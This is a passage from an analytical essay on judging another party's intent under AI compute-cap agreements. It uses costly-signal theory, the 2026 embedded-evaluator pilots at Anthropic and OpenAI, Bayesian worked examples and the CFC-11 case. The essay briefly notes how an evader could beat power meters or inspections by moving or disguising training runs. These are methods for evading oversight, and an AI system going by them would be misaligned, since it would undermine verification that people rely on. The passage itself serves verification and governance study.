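Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, developed a related account for rival states in a 2000 article and in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his models, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate if the other side does, while an untrustworthy one prefers to take advantage. Neither knows which kind it faces, so two trustworthy states may end up in an arms race. One of them can break out of this by making a concession that leaves it somewhat exposed. It must be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state could survive having misjudged its rival.

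Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. A state planning to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to start by withdrawing tanks. Years of Soviet speeches about peace had been much less convincing, since a Soviet Union with aggressive plans could have given the same speeches.

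States A and B could reassure each other in steps, starting with a concession whose loss either could bear. But a concession can lose its value quickly if it is easy to reverse. B could return tanks to Eastern Europe only slowly and in full view, but it could switch an idle cluster back on in an afternoon. Shutting down the cluster is therefore a weak signal unless B also makes it slow to restart, which lengthens the breakout time.

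### Would B have done it anyway?

The model suggests that, when B complies only partially, A should ask which obligations B kept, what B in particular gave up to keep them, and whether B would have done the same without an agreement. The last question is the hardest because A can't observe what B would have done without one.

Political scientists have argued over the same question for treaties in general. In 2000 Beth Simmons published a study of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which states promise not to restrict payments for everyday trade. States can delay accepting the article, so she could compare those that had accepted it with those that had not. She found that acceptance made states less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment itself affected their behavior.

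Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the two groups differed before any government made the promise, because those that accepted the article were the ones that already meant to keep payments free. She estimated the decisions to accept and to comply together, to allow for differences that researchers cannot observe, and found that the commitment had little effect of its own. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's example of orchestras playing easy music raises a similar doubt, but the orchestras choose what to promise, whereas von Stein's states choose whether to promise.

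Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year. They accepted that selection was a problem but disputed von Stein's statistical method, which depends on strong assumptions about unobserved factors. When they compared states that were similar before the commitment, they again found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original estimate. They also pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain. That seems right, so evidence of one does not disprove the other. But their comparison can only account for factors that somebody measured, so it does not fully answer von Stein's worry about hidden intentions.

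Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that scholars now usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative mechanisms. If the cap mainly screens, A can infer from B's decision to join that B had little interest in giant training runs and would probably behave much the same if the agreement collapsed. If it mainly constrains, A gets more from the cap but learns less about what B wants. A should welcome compliance from an exploiter that fears inspection, but should not take it as a reason to cut the inspections.

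A can get some evidence of what B would have done without the agreement by looking at what B was doing before it, what similar states outside it do, and whether B's conduct changed on the date an obligation took effect. If B had never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and had no plans to, A learns very little from B staying below a cap of 10^26. A learns much more if B dismantled a half-finished project in the week the cap began.

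### How observers read signals

All of this assumes that A reads the evidence sensibly. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun, tested that assumption with two survey experiments on the American public about relations with Iran. The people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. The usual theory predicts that a costly concession will reassure everyone to some extent, and that sceptics have the most room to change their minds. Professional analysts might do better than the public, but legislators and voters also decide whether an agreement survives.

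Quek's earlier paper, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), reports an experiment in which senders used costly signals much as the theory predicts, but receivers did not respond as it predicts. B could therefore make a real sacrifice, expect A to understand it, and mistake A's indifference for hostility. This is in some tension with Quek's later finding that high costs can improve credibility. The safest reading is that receivers sometimes respond to costs, but B shouldn't count on it.

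People also judge an offer by who makes it. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Ninety per cent of those told that the plan came from President Reagan thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from Gorbachev. Psychologists use the term "reactive devaluation" for thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. In 2002, Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported that Jewish Israelis rated an Israeli peace proposal lower if they believed Palestinians had written it.

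Some of that drop may be reasonable. A person who knows little about missiles can sensibly guess that a Soviet plan would suit the Soviet Union. The mistake is to judge a plan only by who sent it when its terms could be assessed. A's analysts could guard against this by grading each concession before they know which state made it. They should also write down in advance what would reassure them. Otherwise, they can dismiss whatever B does as easy after the fact.

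### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

The theory is useful in AI, where companies often announce their good intentions. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied all four of Quek's mechanisms to AI. CSET looks for pledges that would harm a party politically, financially or in reputation if the party broke them. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product, a delay the study classed as an installment cost. That may be right, but only Anthropic knew how much business it gave up, and outsiders could not easily rule out that the product needed more work anyway.

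A better test began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed with a promise that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The promises constrained both men a little, since critics could quote them later. But "employee-like" could describe many levels of access, because companies do not give all their employees the same access.

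Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test AI systems for safety problems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

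| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
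| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic may redact narrow categories | Own conclusions; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence |
| Limits | METR may explain what Anthropic removed | Apollo may explain what it could not see or publish |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe terms at Anthropic that look close to what Amodei promised, at least for METR. UA.News reports that METR was the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

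OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The pilot does give assessors real access, including to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within the limits of the agreed access and only for the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).

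Before the pilot, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that outside testers need access equivalent to an employee's, because incidents like the Hugging Face break-in arise long before a model is finished. It then called its arrangement with OpenAI a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". The article also reports that Transluce said its own access was not employee-like. EconoTimes is a weak source for a dispute of this kind, but its account is consistent with the terms Apollo had published.

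OpenAI can still claim to have kept a different promise. The White House accord of September asks companies only to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot plausibly meets that commitment, and notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not Altman's pledge. The company may have quietly replaced the stronger promise with the weaker one, or it may be using the pilot as a first step towards the stronger one. OpenAI could settle this by stating whether Altman's pledge still stands and when it expects to meet it.

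### What the evaluators' access reveals about the companies

The companies had already provided some of what they delivered in the autumn. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, half a year before the pledges, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A company that now lets evaluators query an unreleased model is continuing an existing practice, which is little evidence of whether it takes its pledge seriously. Placing outsiders on site and opening training records go beyond that practice.

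Outside pressure also makes the kept part harder to interpret. OpenAI announced its pilot after a summer of incidents, and in the same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. A company in that position would want to bring in respected evaluators whether or not it planned to act on their findings. In terms of the model, the pressure had made refusal damaging for both types.

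Failing to keep part of a promise does not prove that a company was insincere. A company with something to hide would refuse to open its Slack messages, but so might one that was worried about trade secrets or a lawsuit. Anthropic's example weakens the second explanation, since Anthropic also has trade secrets and gave METR broader access. It does not rule that explanation out, because giving access may have been easier for Anthropic, which had already worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year and would have been familiar with METR's staff.

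The terms on disclosure reveal more than the amount of access. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to withhold it for being unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal. A company that only wants to protect secrets gives up less by granting this right than one that hoped to present a narrow review as proof of safety. Granting it is therefore some evidence of good faith, though a company might also grant it because it expects few people to read the section on limitations.

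Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. One or two refusals would mean little. If OpenAI confirmed every reassuring statement and declined to confirm the worrying ones, it would be hard to argue that it was only protecting secrets. But outsiders might not see that pattern, because Apollo could describe a refused statement only in general terms.

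METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He added that the review had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, so the redactions are not a breach of the pledge.

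It can be hard to judge how much a disclosure hurts the company that makes it. The review found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which was embarrassing for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, and investors might have been glad to hear it. Publishing the finding was a costly signal only if the embarrassment outweighed the appeal to investors, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did. CSET had also warned of the tension behind the redactions, which is that a company may compromise privacy or security when it opens itself up to prove its intentions.

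Companies have less control over how their employees behave around evaluators than over their own announcements. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation. If the two are right, evaluators will learn less than the access terms suggest, because approved employees will be careful about what they say. If OpenAI is right, it enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule, though at an awkward time.

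Apollo's complaint is more credible because it was fairly risky to make. Evaluators depend on the companies for access, and NPR found that this gives the companies the upper hand. An evaluator that criticises its host in public while its own staff are still working in the building risks losing the access it wants to widen, whereas one that praises its host may be protecting the relationship.

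## Estimating intent and testing the estimate

State A still has no log for State B's fifth cluster and has to decide how worried to be. Bayesian updating, a standard method for revising probabilities given evidence, can make that judgment more disciplined. State A first gives each explanation for the missing log a probability, called a prior. It then estimates how probable the evidence would be if each explanation were true, and shifts probability towards the explanations under which the evidence is more probable.

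To keep the arithmetic short, suppose A considers only three of the possible reasons for the missing log: delay, protection of legitimate secrets, and evasion (a hidden training run above the cap). All the numbers about A and B are illustrative.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a missing log | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 60% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 44% |
| Legitimate secrecy | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 37% |
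| Evasion | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 19.5% |

The products add up to 0.41, the overall chance that the log would be missing. A divides each product by 0.41 to get the last column. The probability of evasion has almost doubled, but an innocent explanation is still about four times as likely.

The 0.8 in the table is the probability that an evader would withhold the log, which is easy to confuse with the probability that a party withholding the log is an evader. The first can be high without the second being high, because most parties in B's position are not evading, by A's estimate, and a fair number of those would also have a log missing.

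### Two tests compared

A can learn more by choosing what to ask for. Suppose it asks to inspect the fifth cluster under managed access. If B is delayed but honest, it would have little to fear and would refuse with probability 0.2. If B has military work in the building, it would refuse with probability 0.5, and if it is an evader, with probability 0.9.

Alternatively, A could ask to install a power meter that reports only whether the cluster used enough electricity for a run above the cap. An evader would be just as likely to refuse this. But the meter would not expose the military work, so a B with secrets to protect would now refuse with probability 0.2.

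| | Managed access | Power-meter check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B refuses | 45% | 34% |
| Probability of evasion if B refuses | 39% | 52% |
| Probability of evasion if B agrees | 3.5% | 3% |

The evader behaves identically in both tests, so the whole difference comes from the honest party with secrets. A refusal is stronger evidence of evasion when an honest party has less reason to refuse. A should therefore make its checks easy to accept, even if it doesn't care about B's secrets. This also helps B, because an honest B is less likely to be suspected.

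This depends on B believing that the meter protects its secrets. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced the information leaking from six narrow verification tasks, but those tasks cover much less than a whole agreement would. If B distrusted the meter and refused it as often as it would refuse an inspection, A would be back at 39%.

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do, or could treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. On these numbers, a presumption of guilt would be wrong about half the time when B refuses a meter and more often when B refuses an inspection. Making refusal a procedural violation seems better, because A can be certain that B refused without knowing why. It would also change B's behaviour. If an honest B refused the meter only one time in twenty because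 it knew refusing would count against it, and evaders refused as often as before, a refusal would raise the probability of evasion to 81%.

### How much depends on the starting point

A's prior of 10% for evasion is a judgment, and A's officials will disagree about it. The next table shows the same calculation with other priors, with the remaining probability still split two to one between delay and secrecy.

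| Prior for evasion | After the missing log | After refused managed access | After a refused power meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 11% | 17% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 39% | 52% |
| 30% | 48% | 71% | 81% |
| 50% | 69% | 85% | 91% |

The last column assumes that A asked for the meter and not for an inspection. Even then, the estimates range from 17% to 91%, so one refusal cannot settle an argument between people who started with very different estimates. A's analysts should report a range like this to their government, because a single figure would hide the assumption that matters most.

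They may still agree on the strength of the evidence. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To update, A multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. A refused meter has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2) in every row of the table. A hawk and a dove who both accept that figure can stop arguing about the refusal and argue instead about their priors, for instance how badly B wants a model that the cap forbids.

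The likelihoods are guesses too. If evaders thought they could fool the meter and refused it only half the time, the probability of evasion after a refusal would be 38% instead of 52%. A can replace some of the guesswork with trials. Daley proposes testing verification systems against cheating methods the parties agree on beforehand, with independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. If a team playing the part of B fooled the meter in half the trials, A would have a basis for its estimate of how often evaders would refuse it.

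Leaving out an explanation can distort the estimate more than a wrong number can, because the method divides probability only among the explanations the analyst considers. Suppose an analyst left out secrecy and kept delay and evasion in the ratio of six to one. The prior for evasion would be 14%, and a missing log and a refused inspection would raise the probability to 67%, compared with 39% when secrecy is included.

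### Counting the same evidence twice

Over a year, A might collect ten small grounds for suspicion, such as a late register, a postponed visit or an engineer who missed an interview. Suppose each is 1.5 times as probable if B is evading as if B is honest. Each is weak evidence alone, but if they are independent, together they multiply the odds of evasion by about 58 (1.5^10), raising its probability from 10% to 86.5%.

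Now suppose that B's cabinet ordered a security review of everything that goes to A, and that this order caused all ten problems. If an evader is 1.5 times as likely to issue such an order, A has only one piece of evidence, and the probability rises to just 14%. An analyst who treated the ten problems as independent would be close to accusing B because of one bureaucratic decision.

Real evidence usually falls somewhere between these cases. How much a new finding adds depends on how surprising it would be to someone who already knew about the others. If the first nine delays would lead A to expect a tenth whether or not B was cheating, the tenth adds no evidence either way.

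A weakness of A's own calculation is that it treats the missing log and the refused inspection as independent evidence under any given explanation. But if an overstretched ministry has to both produce the log and arrange the visit, a delayed B that failed at one is quite likely to fail at the other. If the chance of refusal under delay were 50% instead of 20%, the probability of evasion would fall from 39% to 30%.

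### From clarification to intrusive checks

An appendix by Baker and colleagues lists an inspecting party's possible responses to an ambiguous finding in order of increasing severity, starting with a request for clarification. They favour a permanent commission to handle such findings and quote Krass, who argued in a 1985 study that highly qualified experts should deal promptly with ambiguities, misunderstandings and technical violations.

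B could give the same answer whether or not it was evading, but A can learn from the answer if it is specific enough to check. If B replies that a software fault erased the log on 3 March, there should be a repair order, an engineer who remembers the fault and perhaps a similar fault on another cluster with the same software. A reply of "technical difficulties" gives A nothing to check. A should also avoid revealing everything it knows when it asks, because an evader will fit its story to the evidence A has shown it.

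If the answer does not resolve the matter, A can open a focused investigation of the fifth cluster, the organisation that runs it and the people who work there. A would interview more of the staff, sample more of the chips and workloads, and assign more analysts and satellite time than it could assign to every one of B's facilities. Similarly, after certain ambiguous findings, the IAEA makes a nuclear plant's operators and inspectors establish the whole physical inventory again. This is slow and expensive, which Baker and colleagues see as an advantage because the prospect gives the inspected party a reason to keep its records in order.

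They also point out that a focused investigation reduces the ambiguity whether or not it produces clearer evidence of a violation. How much it does so depends on how good the investigation is. Suppose A puts the probability of evasion at 39% after B refuses managed access, and A's investigators have a 70% chance of finding a real violation and a 5% chance of wrongly reporting one. A positive finding raises the probability to 90%, and finding nothing lowers it to 17%. If the investigators had only a 40% chance of finding a real violation, finding nothing would lower it only to 29%. A government that announces that inspectors found nothing should therefore also say how likely they were to detect a real violation.

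The next step is to use methods that the agreement would not normally allow. To protect B's secrets, a compliance test might normally output only a yes or a no. With B's consent, it could output more. Copying a large model could take terabytes, but even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or some training data. B could also let more people examine its declarations to A. Its own engineers could go first, since they might recognise a false statement, and A's inspectors could eventually read B's code.

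By that point the check is no longer confidential, and an honest B has good reasons to refuse it. The comparison between the inspection and the meter therefore gives A a practical reason to take the steps in order. If A starts by demanding the code, it will probably get a refusal that it cannot interpret, whereas B's refusal of a yes-or-no test would be much harder to explain innocently. The remaining options in the appendix are precautionary shutdowns and partial penalties, which A might use even if it expects to learn nothing from them.

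### Changing the conditions

A can also test an explanation by removing the obstacle that B complains of. If the obstacle was real, B's compliance should improve.

| What A does | Explanation it tests | What should follow if the explanation is right | How an evader could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers software and engineers to compile logs | Lack of capacity | B accepts, and the log arrives | Uses the help to produce a convincing false log |
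| Agrees a text stating that every cluster needs a log | Unclear text | B files under the new wording | Files, and moves the forbidden work to something the text omits |
| Accepts a cheaper or less revealing form of proof | Secrecy or expense | B supplies the new proof | Agrees once it has learned to fool the device |
| Sets a deadline | Delay | The log arrives on time, with visible progress before then | Finishes the run first, then files on time |

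As with costly signals, A should write down beforehand what it expects under each explanation, but here it should include dates and probabilities. Otherwise its officials could treat every result as confirming what they already believed.

For example, A might offer technical help with a 30-day deadline and record a probability of 0.8 that the log will arrive if B is merely late, 0.3 if B is protecting secrets and 0.2 if B is evading. If the log still hasn't arrived after 30 days, the probability of delay falls to 18%, from 44% when the log first went missing. Secrecy rises from 37% to 51%, and evasion from 19.5% to 31%. The offer helped test for delay but did little to separate secrecy from evasion, because neither a secretive B nor an evading one was short of engineers.

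The power meter can distinguish between those two explanations. If A now proposes the meter and B refuses, the probability of evasion rises to 67%, and if B agrees, it falls to about 5%, even before the meter has recorded anything. A should choose its next test so that B would behave differently depending on which of the remaining explanations is true.

Passing a test is weaker evidence if a strategic party can fake the result. B could move the work or clear the machines before inspectors arrived for managed access. It could evade the power meter by shifting the forbidden run to an undeclared cluster or disguising it as permitted work. Baker and colleagues list some of the relevant problems as unsolved, including predicting how much power a given AI job should draw and detecting code written to deceive inspectors who rerun part of it. Until engineers solve these problems, A should allow for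 a real chance that an evader would accept the meter and beat it.

But an evader may have to stop evading to pass the test. If the meter works and covers every cluster large enough for a forbidden run, B cannot both accept it and keep training above the cap. A then gets the compliance it wanted, even if it never learns what B had been planning.

How useful these steps are depends on their timing. The fifth cluster could reach the cap in about 116 days, so a 120-day deadline would let an evader complete the run and then supply a doctored log. A 30-day deadline would catch the run a quarter of the way through. Daley similarly says of agreements in general that finding a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning." A may therefore have to offer help, clarify the text and propose the meter in the same week. A will then find it harder to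 tell which obstacle had been holding B back, but this is a reasonable tradeoff for an earlier answer.

### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

In 2018, scientists and diplomats faced a problem like A's when they learned that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned worldwide because it destroys the ozone layer, were rising. CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam and refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing it by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), China was the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals and received the most money from the fund that helps developing countries switch to substitutes. It had a strong record of compliance until 2018.

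The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell by 0.8% a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the Protocol's scientific panel, concluded that emissions had begun to rise in 2013. From 2014 to 2017, emissions averaged about 13,000 tonnes a year more than from 2008 to 2012, plus or minus 7,000 tonnes. Researchers first reported the rise in *Nature* in May 2018, five years after it began.

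New production was not the only possible cause, so scientists tested the alternatives:

- Old foam and equipment still contain large amounts of CFC-11, which escapes slowly. Two separate analyses found that faster leakage from these stocks was unlikely to explain the rise.
- Changes in the circulation of the atmosphere can imitate a change in emissions. The researchers who discovered the rise had warned that these might account for as much as 40 to 60% of it, but a later analysis that corrected for them still found an increase of about 13,000 tonnes.
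- Volcanoes and other natural sources could not be responsible, because air trapped in polar snow before industrial production contains no measurable CFC-11.
- Two monitoring networks both detected the rise, though one put it at 11,000 tonnes a year and the other at 17,000, so a fault in one set of instruments was not the cause.

The two networks are not fully independent, because both rely on an estimate of how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere, about 52 years, to convert concentrations into emissions. An error in that estimate would affect both in the same way. It would mainly shift the whole record up or down, with little effect on the year-to-year changes, which were the evidence that mattered.

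The Protocol's technical panel concluded that unreported manufacturing was the most likely explanation but did not say who was responsible, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the source was probably in the north. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then narrowed down the location with air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan. Plumes of polluted air produce short spikes in the readings, and researchers can use wind models to estimate where each plume came from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. Chipperfield and colleagues put this at 60% of the global increase, give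 or take 40 percentage points.

Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* and Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China* both reported this result, and the latter named the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Both articles rely on the same air samples, so treating them as two confirmations would count the same evidence twice.

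The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in Britain, had more independent evidence. In July 2018 it published an undercover investigation of Chinese companies that make polyurethane foam. More than 85% of those it surveyed confirmed using CFC-11, according to EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions*. EIA knew from the Nature paper to look in East Asia, but its evidence came from conversations and chemical samples, which don't have the weaknesses of wind models.

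EIA also proposed a motive. Around 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, and in 2013 it began to phase out the chemical that many foam makers had adopted in place of CFC-11. The price of the substitute rose, and some companies secretly went back to the banned gas. The dates fit the rise in emissions well, but Yang presents this explanation as EIA's hypothesis.

### China's response

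Yang attended the July 2018 meeting where China first responded. The Chinese delegation praised the Nature paper but denounced EIA's report as "baseless accusations" drawn from unreliable sources. It also said the authorities had already begun checking the 19 companies EIA had named. They had found no evidence against nine, were waiting for test results on one and were still investigating the other nine. In a letter weeks later, the Chinese embassy in London reported that twelve companies were clear, one was positive and six were unresolved, and disclosed that inspectors had found two illegal producers, as EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* recounts.

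Between August and October, inspectors visited 1,172 companies. They found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them and 29.9 tonnes of the gas at two production sites. In November, China told the other parties that its system for monitoring such chemicals was "extremely weak", and it did not use the remaining scientific uncertainty as an excuse.

In 2019 the Chinese government ran a second national campaign with portable detectors, set up a hotline with rewards for informants and invited EIA to discuss enforcement. It also issued a legal opinion confirming that the offence of producing without a permit covered substances that China had already phased out. The government had evidently not expected anyone to go back to CFC-11, and its inspectors had lacked the equipment and suitable penalties to deal with it.

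In 2019 eastern China emitted about 10,000 tonnes less than its 2014 to 2017 average, and global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the rise. Because the episode was short, Chipperfield and colleagues expect it to delay the ozone layer's recovery worldwide by only 0.4 to 1.3 years.

### Who intended what?

The case for deliberate evasion by the companies is strong. They bought the gas from small underground plants and mixed it into other ingredients, which made it hard to detect. Managers told EIA they could easily hide the evidence when inspectors came, according to UPI's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*.

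The government's intent is much less clear. Yang's account fits a state that failed to supervise thousands of small firms. China had consolidated the legal production of these chemicals into about 50 companies and inspected them often, but there were too many foam makers to handle the same way. A secret national policy is also hard to reconcile with a few makeshift plants selling to builders' suppliers for a modest saving.

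The crackdown is weak evidence of good faith. A government that had known nothing of the violations would have acted once foreign scientists published the evidence, and a government whose local officials had tolerated them probably would have too, since it now had a reputation to repair. If both would have acted, the likelihood ratio is close to one. Records from before May 2018 of what inspectors had seen and reported would be far better evidence. The invitation to EIA and the rewards for informants are somewhat stronger evidence than the raids, because they make future violations harder to conceal, which a government that meant to tolerate violations would have had reason to avoid.

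Even the effect of the crackdown is uncertain. Emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make together with CFC-11, dropped sharply in eastern China after 2016. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for both, began to fall around 2017. Illegal production may therefore have been declining before anyone exposed it, with CFC-11 emissions falling later because recently made foam was still releasing the gas. This evidence is only suggestive, because plants can make CFC-11 without CFC-12, and carbon tetrachloride has other sources. China also changed its inspections, equipment and legal guidance within about a year, so nobody can say which change had the most effect.

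Official inspectors found only 29.9 tonnes, less than half of one per cent of eastern China's extra emissions in a single year. A raid only finds what is on the premises that day, but EIA was right to object that the enforcement data did not explain emissions on this scale. Larger producers may have escaped detection or closed before the inspectors arrived. Fewer than 1% of the inspected companies had CFC-11 products, while 85% of the companies in EIA's survey admitted using the gas. The samples were different, and EIA presumably targeted companies it suspected. Still, if a factory that breaks the rules can easily pass an inspection, passing is weak evidence of compliance.

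Much of the global rise may have come from outside eastern China. The monitoring stations cannot detect emissions from most of Africa and South America or from large parts of Asia. Chipperfield and colleagues also could not tell whether illegal production had stopped completely. Buildings and equipment in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before, which will leak for decades. Global emissions in 2019 were between 1,000 and 50,000 tonnes higher than they would have been if the ban had been fully obeyed.

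The parties to the Protocol could act before resolving all this. In 2018 they told its secretariat to consider responses to illegal production together with the fund that pays for substitutes. According to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*, involving the fund could lead either to financial penalties or to more help with the cost of compliance. These responses would suit opposite explanations of the breach. Yang judges that China's cooperation spared it a penalty and even a formal finding that it was the source.

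Since 2022 scientists have detected unexpected emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, and China again became the main suspect. The CFC-11 case is a fair reason to set a higher prior for illegal production by Chinese companies, because it showed how little the government could see of what they were doing. It is a much weaker reason to raise the prior that the government would decide to cheat.

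## Choosing a response before intent is known

State A could prove that State B had cheated and still gain nothing. In January 1961, when most of the debate was about how to detect violations, Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, asked in *Foreign Affairs* what would happen after one was detected. He argued that a government may cheat even if it expects to be caught, provided it thinks it can discourage, get round or absorb the response.

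In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) listed four consequences a violator might face: world opinion might turn against it, or the injured country might react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or take punitive military measures that go further. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also thought restorative measures would deter poorly, because a violator who is caught ends up where it would have been with no treaty, and one who escapes detection is ahead. Punitive measures deter better, but the injured country must spend more on defence and risk an arms race.

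Iklé started from a detected violation, but A can only estimate the probability that B is evading the cap. A therefore has to decide how high that probability must be before it acts, and what to do if it is lower.

### How sure does A need to be?

Suppose that A would lose 1, through lost trust and possible retaliation, by penalising an honest B, and would lose 4 by leaving a real violation unanswered. Suppose also that a justified penalty prevents the whole loss from the violation. (These numbers and the others about A and B are illustrative.) If p is the probability of evasion, A's expected loss is 1 − p with a penalty and 4p without one. The penalty is the better choice when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 20%.

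A's estimate was 19.5% after the missing log and 52% if B also refused the power-meter check. The first is just below the 20% threshold and the second is well above it. But A's estimate is much too rough for a half-point gap to mean anything, and the costs are guesses too. If an unanswered violation cost 9 instead of 4, the threshold would be 10%.

Milder responses have lower thresholds because they do less damage if B is innocent, but they also prevent less of the loss if B is guilty.

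| Response | Cost if B is honest | Loss prevented if B is evading | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed question | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% | From 2% to 8% |
| Extra inspection | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6% | From 8% to 21% |
| Shutdown of the fifth cluster | 0.5 | 3 | 14% | From 21% to 33% |
| Full penalty | 1 | 4 | 20% | Above 33% |

The penalty beats doing nothing at a probability of 20%, but a gentler response beats the penalty until the probability reaches 33%. A government that considers only punishment and inaction will punish too early. On these numbers, A should ask for an inspection when the log is missing and impose the penalty once B has refused the meter.

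The table probably undervalues the first two responses, since a question or an inspection also gives A information it can use before choosing a harsher response. The table also leaves out any harm from delay.

### How long can A wait?

At 40% utilisation, B's fifth cluster performs 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second and would reach the cap of 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. All five clusters together would reach it in 29 days, but this mostly applies if B has given up hiding, because hiding would also require B to falsify the logs of the other four clusters.

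Reaching the cap gives B no advantage in itself, since a run of that size is legal. If a significant advantage required three times as much computation, the breakout time would be 434 days on the fifth cluster or 87 days on all five.

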